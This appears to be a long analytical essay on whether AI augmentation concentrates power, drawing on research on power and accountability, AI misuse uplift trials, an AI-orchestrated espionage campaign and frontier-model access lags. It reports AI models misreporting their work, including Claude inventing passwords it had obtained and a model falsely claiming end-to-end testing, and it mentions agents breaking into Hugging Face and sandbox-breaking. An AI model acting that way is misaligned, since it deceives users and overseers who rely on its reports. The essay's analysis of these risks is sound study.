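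Bendahan and colleagues had also measured the leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire some weeks earlier. Honest leaders took less at the start, but their honesty didn't detectably protect them as their power grew. This weakens the case for solving the problem by choosing honest people, and it doesn't fit easily with what DeCelles and colleagues found about moral identity. However, the two teams measured different traits, and DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power rather than control over people's pay.

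Power also had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone. *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the University of Melbourne's summary of research by Mead and colleagues (2018), reports that power increases people's sense of entitlement, especially in those who want power most. If so, the claims in Acton's saying reinforce one another, because the people who seek power are also the ones it changes most.

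### Pooled results

The latest pooled analyses disagree about how much power matters overall. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. In all of them, researchers briefly made some people feel more powerful than others. On average, this had no significant effect on helping, giving or cooperating. The result was similar whether people had a powerful role or only remembered having one.

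Whether other people could see the behaviour did matter. When they could, powerful participants behaved considerably better than powerless ones, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. When nobody could see, powerful participants behaved somewhat worse, though that difference just missed statistical significance. Only 23 of the 106 results came from experiments that made clear whether behaviour was visible. Several entries in the data also list a negative effect with an error range entirely above zero, so somebody should recheck the analysis before relying on it.

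Zhang and Wei (2023) looked instead at unethical behaviour in 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while those with more status, meaning the respect of others, behaved more ethically. Both analyses could be right, since a manager may give to charity as before and still falsify her expenses. Both also indicate that other people's opinions restrain behaviour, but someone who governs through machines could have enormous power without needing anyone's respect.

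Much augmentation, however, gives people no power over anyone else. An assistant that sorts out a woman's taxes and plans her week gives her more control over her own life. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* (2018) draws this distinction, and its title states its conclusion. If that is right, the psychology of power is a reason to worry about an AI that helps someone command other people, but much less of a reason to worry about most uses of AI.

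### Mayors and members of parliament

Laboratory leaders hold power for only an hour or so, so we should also look at people in real offices. In 2003 the Brazilian government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the audit reports in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011). Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can hope for re-election. They misappropriated 27 per cent less than second-term mayors.

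Second-term mayors have also won twice and had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win again, and with first-term mayors who had held political office before, and still found a difference.

This is evidence about accountability more than about power. A mayor has the same office in both terms, but in the second, voters can no longer vote him out. If a typical second-term mayor stole 100,000 reais, a similar mayor facing re-election would have stolen about 73,000. The prospect of re-election therefore reduced theft, but most of it happened anyway. Second-term mayors also still faced some restraints, since they had auditors, courts and parties to think about.

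Close elections come nearer to assigning power at random, because luck largely decides who wins. In *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig used the asset declarations that all candidates must file to compare Indian politicians who won seats with the runners-up. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, and the difference remained in very close races. It came mainly from politicians who became ministers.

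The pattern is what one would expect if people use power for their own benefit when they have enough of it to be worth using. But growing richer in office isn't proof of corruption, and politicians fill in these declarations themselves. The pattern is also weak evidence about whether office changes people, because the runners-up might have done the same with the same opportunities.

### Who wants the job

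Two studies give opposite answers on whether dishonest people seek power. In both, students privately rolled a die and were paid according to the numbers they reported, so an improbable run of high numbers suggested cheating. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang, 2017) found that students in India who seemed to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Sebastian Barfort and colleagues, 2019) found that in Denmark the more honest students tended to want them.

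The likely reason is that the jobs offered different things. A dishonest Dane who wants money can earn more in a private company, whereas an Indian official may have more chances to take bribes. On this view, no fixed type of person seeks power, and the type it attracts depends on institutions. Control of powerful AI would offer money, fame and the chance to do good, so it could attract both types. Government jobs also give people only modest power, and neither study covered people who want to rule a country.

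### Rulers with and without colleagues

The evidence for power on that scale is historical. Political scientists distinguish personal dictatorships, in which one man controls appointments and the security services, from collective ones, in which a party leadership or a group of officers can restrain or remove the leader. Both kinds have a lot of power over ordinary citizens, so comparing them helps to show what happens when the people around a ruler can no longer restrain him.

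In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of government started military conflicts after the Second World War. Personal dictatorships started them especially often, while civilian dictatorships whose leaders answered to a party elite started no more than democracies did. In *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (2020), Erica Frantz and colleagues followed dictatorships over time and found that repression increased as leaders took more power for themselves.

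Neither result shows that power changed the rulers. Weeks suggests that nobody can punish personal dictators for starting a reckless war, but also that violent men are more likely to win the struggle to become one. A leader may also concentrate power because he is already planning a crackdown. Rulers who share power can also behave brutally. The heads of the army, navy and air force shared power in the junta that took over Argentina in 1976, and an official commission later documented almost 9,000 disappearances.

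Some rulers have given up power. Julius Nyerere retired as president of Tanzania in 1985, after more than two decades in charge. Jerry Rawlings, who took power in Ghana by coup in 1979 and again in 1981, later won two elections and left office in 2001 when his second term ended. These cases show that power does not corrupt everyone completely. But a ruler who gives up power may still have abused it. Sulla resigned the Roman dictatorship only after he had published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. All three men had some prospect of a safe retirement, which a ruler with many crimes to answer for may not have.

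### A ruler who needs nobody

The laboratory evidence is a poor guide to how badly a person would behave if AI meant they no longer needed supporters. The participants were mostly students, the sums were small, and the rules of the game allowed what they did. A student may take a few extra dollars because the experimenter offers the option, yet never steal from a colleague. But if four in five leaders will, for a few dollars, break a rule they have just endorsed, it would be unwise to rely on principle to restrain someone who could gain control of a country.

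Twentieth-century dictators are closer in scale, but their officials could refuse orders, and the dictators had good reason to fear them. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. Stalin had some 680,000 people executed in 1937 and 1938, many of them party members and officers. One common explanation is that he feared disloyalty in a coming war.

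A ruler whose police and army were machines would have less to fear from his subordinates, so he might have less reason for purges of this kind. He would also have nobody to restrain him if he wanted one anyway. We can't learn from history which effect would be larger, because no ruler has ever been free of both the fear and the restraint. It seems unwise to assume that the loss of fear would matter more. Rulers can be cruel for other reasons, and the personal dictators whom Weeks and Frantz studied had already weakened the people around them without becoming gentler.

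Across this evidence, accountability has a clearer effect than power itself. Brazilian mayors stole more when voters couldn't punish them, and dictators fought more when no colleague could remove them. The evidence that power alters a person's character is much thinner. This helps the case for augmentation when the better tools go to people who can still be watched and removed, such as doctors, engineers and elected officials. It weakens the case for putting one trusted person in charge of very powerful AI, because that trust is based on how the person behaved while others could still stop them.

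### Leaders chosen by lot

One experiment could test most of these questions. Researchers might recruit several hundred people for a six-month study, ask who wants to manage a small charitable fund, and choose managers at random from both those who do and those who don't. Every manager would have the same AI agents and the same opportunities to divert money. For half of the managers, the agents would make payments directly. For the rest, two human colleagues would have to carry out each payment. Before and after the six months, the researchers would also overpay all participants by the same amount, including those not chosen as managers, and record who returned the money.

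If bad people seek power, those who wanted the job should keep the first overpayment more often than those who were reluctant. If power reveals what people were already like, the managers who kept that overpayment should be the ones who later divert money from the funds. If power changes people, managers should become more likely to keep an overpayment than people who wanted the job but lost the draw. If needing other people is what restrains managers, more money should go missing where the agents paid it out directly, even among managers who seemed equally honest at the start.

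No experiment can give someone control of a country, but governments could run a more realistic test than a charity can. As they replace staff with AI agents, they could choose at random which offices go first and then audit every office, as Brazil has audited municipalities. If abuses rose steeply as the number of people who had to agree fell towards one, the danger would be greater than laboratory results suggest. If abuses did not rise, critics would have to explain why the last few human colleagues matter so much.

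## How much does AI help malicious and reckless users?

Some people already want to hurt others, and many more are careless, so people can do damage with AI without power corrupting them first. How dangerous it is to augment these people depends on how much more harm they would do with AI than without it.

Suppose 100 people try to forge a banknote using library books and the internet, and 2 succeed. If 6 would have succeeded had they also had an AI, the AI triples the success rate, but it accounts for only 4 of the 6 successes. An expert forger who would have succeeded anyway gets no uplift by this measure, even if the AI lets him finish in a week instead of a year. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic therefore considers how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an attack. The total harm also depends on how many people have the tools.

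A malicious user wants to cause harm, or is willing to cause it to get something else, like a man who asks an AI how to poison a reservoir. A reckless user doesn't want to cause harm but uses something he can't check, like a waterworks manager who has an AI rewrite the program that controls the chlorine and installs it untested because he can't read code. A refusal may stop the poisoner, but the manager's request looks like any other programming job.

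### Does alignment help the wrong people?

Philosophers disagree about whether making AI more obedient would do more harm than good. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defended one way to make AI more obedient, which is to build language agents. These agents think with a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. People can give them goals in words and read their plans, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to be easier to align and less likely to escape human control.

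Inchul Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts this and builds an objection on it:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with people's intentions.
2. They therefore also make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions.
3. This makes it more likely that someone will build harmful AI, and the damage will probably outweigh the benefits.

Yum is confident that misuse would increase but considers it more speculative that the technology would do more harm than good overall. Yum argues that the worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic, may be irreversible, while no benefit guarantees humanity's survival. Criminals also don't wait for regulatory approval, while the maker of a cancer test must, and it is generally easier to cause harm than to sustain a benefit. Yum doubts that companies could keep such agents from bad actors, since hackers steal software and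 users find ways around refusals. Being able to read an AI's plans may also encourage misuse. A group that wants a biological weapon might hesitate to use an AI that could make mistakes the group can't see, but go ahead if it can read what the AI intends.

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that Yum makes the wrong comparison. Yum weighs good outcomes of aligned AI, such as better cancer detection, against bad ones, such as more surveillance. But better computer vision will probably bring much of that surveillance whether or not anyone solves alignment, so it shouldn't count against alignment. Yum's list of bad outcomes also omits the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent, in which humans lose control of an AI. Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, citing translation software that comically mangled a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear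 misalignment are worried about advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended.

Suppose an alignment method cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 4% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 7%. (These figures are invented.) Yum would be right that misuse had become much more likely, but the combined risk would have fallen from 13% to 11%. If both catastrophes are equally bad, the method would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of misuse by more than 6 percentage points.

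Kirk-Giannini is right about the comparison but offers no figures for it either. The reply therefore shows that Yum hasn't established the pessimistic conclusion, which may still be true. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both dangers severe. Further progress requires asking how much AI adds to what malicious people can do.

### Novices in a laboratory

The usual worry about novices is that AI will help them make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI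 with their safety filters switched off.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence of three tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The groups differ by one person on the main result. With so few successes, the figures are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to a quarter or multiplying them by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

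The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference was statistically significant only among regular attenders. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval runs from a small hindrance to more than a doubling. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Together these results suggest modest uplift and make a tenfold uplift from those models on such tasks unlikely.

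Participants often couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. On one task, the models frequently suggested incorrect materials. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

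The trial is also weak evidence about whether a novice could make a dangerous virus alone. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier. But newer models or better training might have helped the AI group more.

AI helps novices much more on problems they can solve at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the result needs repeating with a larger group. These findings don't contradict the laboratory trial, because someone can know the right answer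 and still make mistakes when carrying out the experiment.

### What experts gain

Both studies used models from 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes trials with a newer model, but they were small and took place on paper. Five teams planned an imaginary biological attack. Each had a PhD biologist, an operations specialist and someone skilled at using AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did better than three who had only the internet, but the groups were too small to show by how much.

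Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it has put extra restrictions on the version it sells to the public. The company judges that the model can't yet replace most world-class experts, but says this was much less clear than for earlier models.

In the chemistry tests, people with more expertise benefited more from the model. Biologists who tested it found occasional errors that would be catastrophic if nobody caught them, and it often carried out flawed requests even after detecting the flaw. Experts can correct such mistakes, so a fallible AI may help them more than it helps novices, and the danger may not come only from amateurs.

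### Spies and thieves

Computer crime needs no laboratory, so AI can do much more of the work. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic describes a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it broke into a handful of them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the spies were close to being approvers.

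These figures don't measure uplift, and Anthropic doesn't estimate what GTG-1002 would have achieved without Claude. An accountant whose spreadsheet does 90 per cent of his sums might have reached the same totals by hand, only later. Similarly, a state can hire hackers to do the work. The group probably gained more in speed and scale than in new abilities.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the spies had to check its results. A more reliable Claude would have been more useful to both the spies and honest customers, which supports Yum's claim that improvements for good users also help bad ones.

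Less skilled criminals now work in a similar way. According to Anthropic, between December 2025 and August 2026 a politically motivated hacker and several people out for money each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. One of the criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organise the AI's work rather than by their technical skill.

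This suggests much more uplift for unskilled hackers than Hong and colleagues found for unskilled biologists, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and it knows only about the misuse it caught among its own customers. Its comparison with a year earlier is based on its investigators' judgement and has no control group.

### Uplift for defenders

People who protect others can gain from AI too. In an exercise described in Anthropic's system card, six biologists with PhDs each teamed up with a specialist in using AI. Each team planned how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts on plant disease. Two of the three teams without such an expert produced better plans than any of the teams with one.

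Independent graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, with a range of 40 to 95. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, so they were about 36 times as fast. If the graders were counting one person's working days, the teams were about 18 times as fast, because each had two people. No team did the task without AI, so the speedup is based on the graders' estimate. Anthropic also couldn't test whether the plans would work.

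The same exercise is some of Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model is becoming dangerous, because an AI that can do the work of an expert on crop disease might also do the work of a weapons expert. Even if AI helps defenders and attackers equally in theory, their results may differ, because a defender has to get a new crop approved by regulators and planted on thousands of farms, whereas an attacker can ignore regulators.

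### Users who meant no harm

In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a legal brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and accepted its answer that it was. A judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found that they had acted in bad faith by standing by the decisions after others questioned whether they existed, but the original mistake was simply careless.

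The lawyers could have looked the decisions up in a few minutes. Someone who asks an AI for work beyond his own ability may have no such easy check. The AI may also wrongly tell him that it has checked the work, and if he believes it, he can be reckless without realising it. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes one case in which it reported a software release as healthy without properly verifying this, and another in which it falsely reported that it had tested its work from end to end.

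Careless use can do more damage when the AI also acts on its own. The lawyers' false citations had to get past their opponents and a judge, who discovered them, but nobody stopped OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face. The agents of 2026 were also far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, so autonomy explains only part of the difference.

### Advisers or agents

Zhang and colleagues found that novices using AI models often scored lower on the study's problems than the models did alone. A malicious novice may therefore get more help from an AI agent than from an AI adviser, at least when a computer can do the whole job. In a laboratory, the novice still has to do the work by hand, though Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once AI can use tools that automate laboratory work. Experts have more reason to stay involved, as GTG-1002 did when it checked Claude's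 claims.

In the ledger of invented risks, misuse is 3 for autonomous AI and 6 for augmentation. The evidence on computer crime suggests that 3 is too low, since criminals can give orders to autonomous agents too. A 3 would be reasonable only if few people could direct such agents, or if the agents refused harmful orders much more reliably than assistants do. If misuse were 6 in both columns, autonomous AI would total 23 and augmentation 20.

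A trial could compare the two directly. Researchers could build a closed network of simulated companies and recruit both novices and professional security testers. They would randomly assign each person to use the internet alone, an AI that only answers questions, or the same AI working as an agent. Some people would attack the network and others would defend it. Everyone would also do an ordinary maintenance job in which the researchers had hidden a fault in the AI's work, to see who used that work without checking it.

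The tasks should be easier than those in the laboratory trial. If only 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, researchers need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

If attackers did more damage with the agent than with the adviser, and more people let the hidden fault through, defenders of augmentation could argue that autonomous AI is worse for both misuse and error. If attackers did just as much damage with the adviser, critics could say that keeping a person in charge doesn't protect against harm when that person intends it.

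## Who gets the strongest AI first?

Outside a trial, where everyone can be given the same AI, people get different AI at different times. In late 2026 a new model usually goes first to the staff of the company that built it, then to selected partners and government testers, and then to paying customers. People who depend on open-weight models wait longest for something comparable. The further ahead the early users are, the stronger the objection that augmentation gives power to a few.

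### Restricted releases

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, but didn't release it to the public. It gave the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Programmer Simon Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) supports the restriction. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. The programme began with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

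OpenAI and Google have since restricted new models for shorter periods. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, approved members of Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, could immediately use it to look for vulnerabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Other paying customers were to get access within days. Users on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan would not get access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it first to security partners vetted through its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that these partners may not share or resell their access.

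Access has widened since October, but not to every model. Google opened Argon to paying customers, but not free users, about two weeks after the announcement (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and asked organisations to apply for it through Daybreak. Four days later, Anthropic offered Fable to all users but Mythos only to organisations that apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

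Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that block risky security work, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Having Fable instead of Mythos therefore makes almost no difference to an accountant, but it may severely limit a virologist.

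Governments also get early access, and they can decide who else gets it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Astra went through the White House's voluntary review and that officials asked for no changes to its safety measures. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. After the US government lifted export controls on Mythos 5, an earlier version, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations, so access can depend on a customer's nationality as well as its money.

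### What the laboratories use themselves

The people who train a model get it before any partner does. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon while it was still closed to the public, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google says Argon agents freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in its data centres, and that the model helped raise code submissions by AI agents by more than 35 per cent.

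In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at once on one platform. It also said Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Like Google's figures, these are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much Claude had led.

METR has since provided some outside evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training in July, August–September and September–October. All three were better than any model the public had seen, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is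 recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best of these models said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. It's hard to know how much to trust such answers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic's models were also improving only about twice as fast as before. Amdahl's law could reconcile this with the reported 12-fold gain, since experiments may take as long as ever even when coding is much faster.

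If Fable 5.2 is one of the three models, Anthropic's staff had it for between a few weeks and four months before customers did. That head start can be valuable. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, compared with 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1. If those scores carry over to real work, someone with Fable 5.2 could delegate more than twice as many such projects as someone still using Fable 5.1.

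### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January. In a September analysis, it estimated that the frontier was advancing by about 14 points a year, a rate at which a four-month lag would equal about 5 points. But the average gap it measured was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

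Part of the reason may be that progress comes in jumps. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so it was already 2 points above Kimi's level on the day it was released. GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi, was another 6 points higher. That makes a gap of 8 points, although five months of average progress would be worth only 6. (Each score has a margin of error of several points, so a single pair of models proves little.)

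The lag on this index has changed little since Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months, or about 7 points. The lag is longer in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The same page reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for security, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

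A six-month lead can therefore help defenders a lot, because they can find flaws and release patches before anyone can download a model able to exploit them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has worked with successive Claude models all year, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But Anthropic says the slow part of security work is now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws. A company that takes eight months to install a patch gets little protection from finding the flaw six months early.

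### Faster research from a small lead

A four-month lead matters more if AI speeds up AI research, because a company working at double speed makes eight months of ordinary progress in that time. METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

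The gap between the leader and its followers depends on whether the followers speed up too. In the table below, the leader starts 8 points ahead, and the ordinary pace is 14 points a year.

| Leader's points per year | Follower's points per year | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 8 |
| 28 | 14 | 22 |
| 28 | 21 | 15 |
| 28 | 28 | 8 |

Followers can speed up by using AI in their own research, learning from what the leaders publish, or training their models on the leaders' outputs. The fairly steady lag of open-weight models suggests that followers have so far nearly kept up with the models that companies *release*.

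But the released models understate the gap. If a laboratory's staff use a model for three months before customers get it, an open-weight model four months behind the released frontier is seven months behind the one the staff are using. If the staff use those three months to build the next model faster, outsiders may see nothing unusual until that model comes out. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Including the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

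Ajeya Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Her conclusion depends heavily on whether the acceleration does compound. METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and skill at these may be a poor guide to the judgement needed to choose a research direction. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from getting faster.

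METR also found that most of the speed-up comes from human researchers who use AI as an assistant and still control the work. So for now, Anthropic's lead is mainly an advantage held by augmented people. METR expects fully autonomous work to matter more before long.

### Unequal gains from the same tool

People don't all gain equally from the same AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled gained most, while the best got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best workers, so beginners could learn their methods from its suggestions.

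Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the opposite in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). In a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, they gave some of them an AI mentor on WhatsApp. The mentor made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while those who were struggling did about 8 per cent worse.

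The difference probably lies in how much the user has to judge. A support worker can send a suggested reply almost unchanged, and the customer soon says if it hasn't worked. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get ten reasonable suggestions, and choosing the wrong one can cost her money. The biology studies fit this pattern fairly well, since AI helped novices much more with written questions, which it can often answer outright, than with laboratory work.

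Neither study compared stronger and weaker models, but *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Ali Merali, 2024) did. In it, 300 professional translators worked with one of 13 models or with none. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made them about 12 per cent faster, and less skilled translators gained four times as much speed as more skilled ones. On work like translation, early access to a better model therefore helps weaker workers most. But the early users who matter most for the concentration of power are researchers, officials and executives, and their work is more like running the Kenyan businesses. If their gains follow the same pattern as the Kenyan owners' did, a better model will widen the lead of people who were already ahead.

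### What outsiders would need to know

Outsiders mostly have to take the laboratories' word for how far ahead they are. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR also said the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

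Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

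His reason is a good one for hiding *how* Anthropic speeds up its research, but it applies much less to the size of its lead. A company could show its lead in months by publishing when each model finished training, when staff began to use it, and when partners and customers got it. It could show its lead in points by publishing, after a short delay, unreleased models' scores on a shared index.

Outsiders would also need to know how much computing power the company's own agents use compared with its customers' agents. Two people with the same model are hardly equal if one can run 30,000 copies and the other can afford three. For restricted models, the company could list which organisations have access, since when, and with which safeguards removed.

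A laboratory could measure the value of its lead by randomly giving some of its research teams the newest internal model and others the best released one. An outside evaluator could then compare how much work the two groups finish in two months. If the teams with the internal model finished only 5 per cent more, early access would matter little, however well the model scored on tests. If they finished twice as much, a few months' lead would be a serious advantage.

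Outsiders could compare the leading laboratories only if every one of them took part in assessments. In a November 2025 progress report, METR said it planned to assess each AI company as a whole and combine the results for the industry, but its November 2026 assessment covers only Anthropic. Without similar figures from OpenAI and Google, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's AI is stronger than its rivals' or only stronger than what the public has.

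## Would giving everyone these tools answer the objection?

If the danger is that a few people get the best AI months before everyone else, one remedy is to give it to everyone. A would-be tyrant would then face millions of opponents with advisers as good as his own. But some of those people would want to poison a reservoir. Wide distribution should therefore lower the risk of a seizure of power and raise the risk of misuse. People who disagree about wide distribution mostly disagree about which risk would change more.

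### The case for spreading AI widely

In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's head Mark Zuckerberg says he wants everyone to have a superintelligent assistant that helps them pursue their own goals. Others in the industry, he says, would rather direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a "dole". He thinks progress has always come from people following their own aspirations.

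The letter adds that Meta will have to be careful about what it open-sources. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a hint that the company might scale back its open releases. An assistant that runs on Meta's computers could spread the benefits of AI to everyone, but only Meta could change it or switch it off. Giving people their own copies of an open-weight model would spread control too, but nobody could take a copy back from someone who misused it.

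Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues on political grounds in *All Watched Over* (2026) that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including governments, safety-minded laboratories and the AI itself. He credits the success of the United States to checks and balances, since its presidents were not all saints or geniuses. He accepts that AI is dangerous, but points out that governments have used real dangers to take away freedoms before. He argues that the loss of liberty in the McCarthy period wasn't worth it, even though there were actual Soviet spies.

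Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, pays more attention to misuse. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, or speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which filtered air already slows the virus and a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak.

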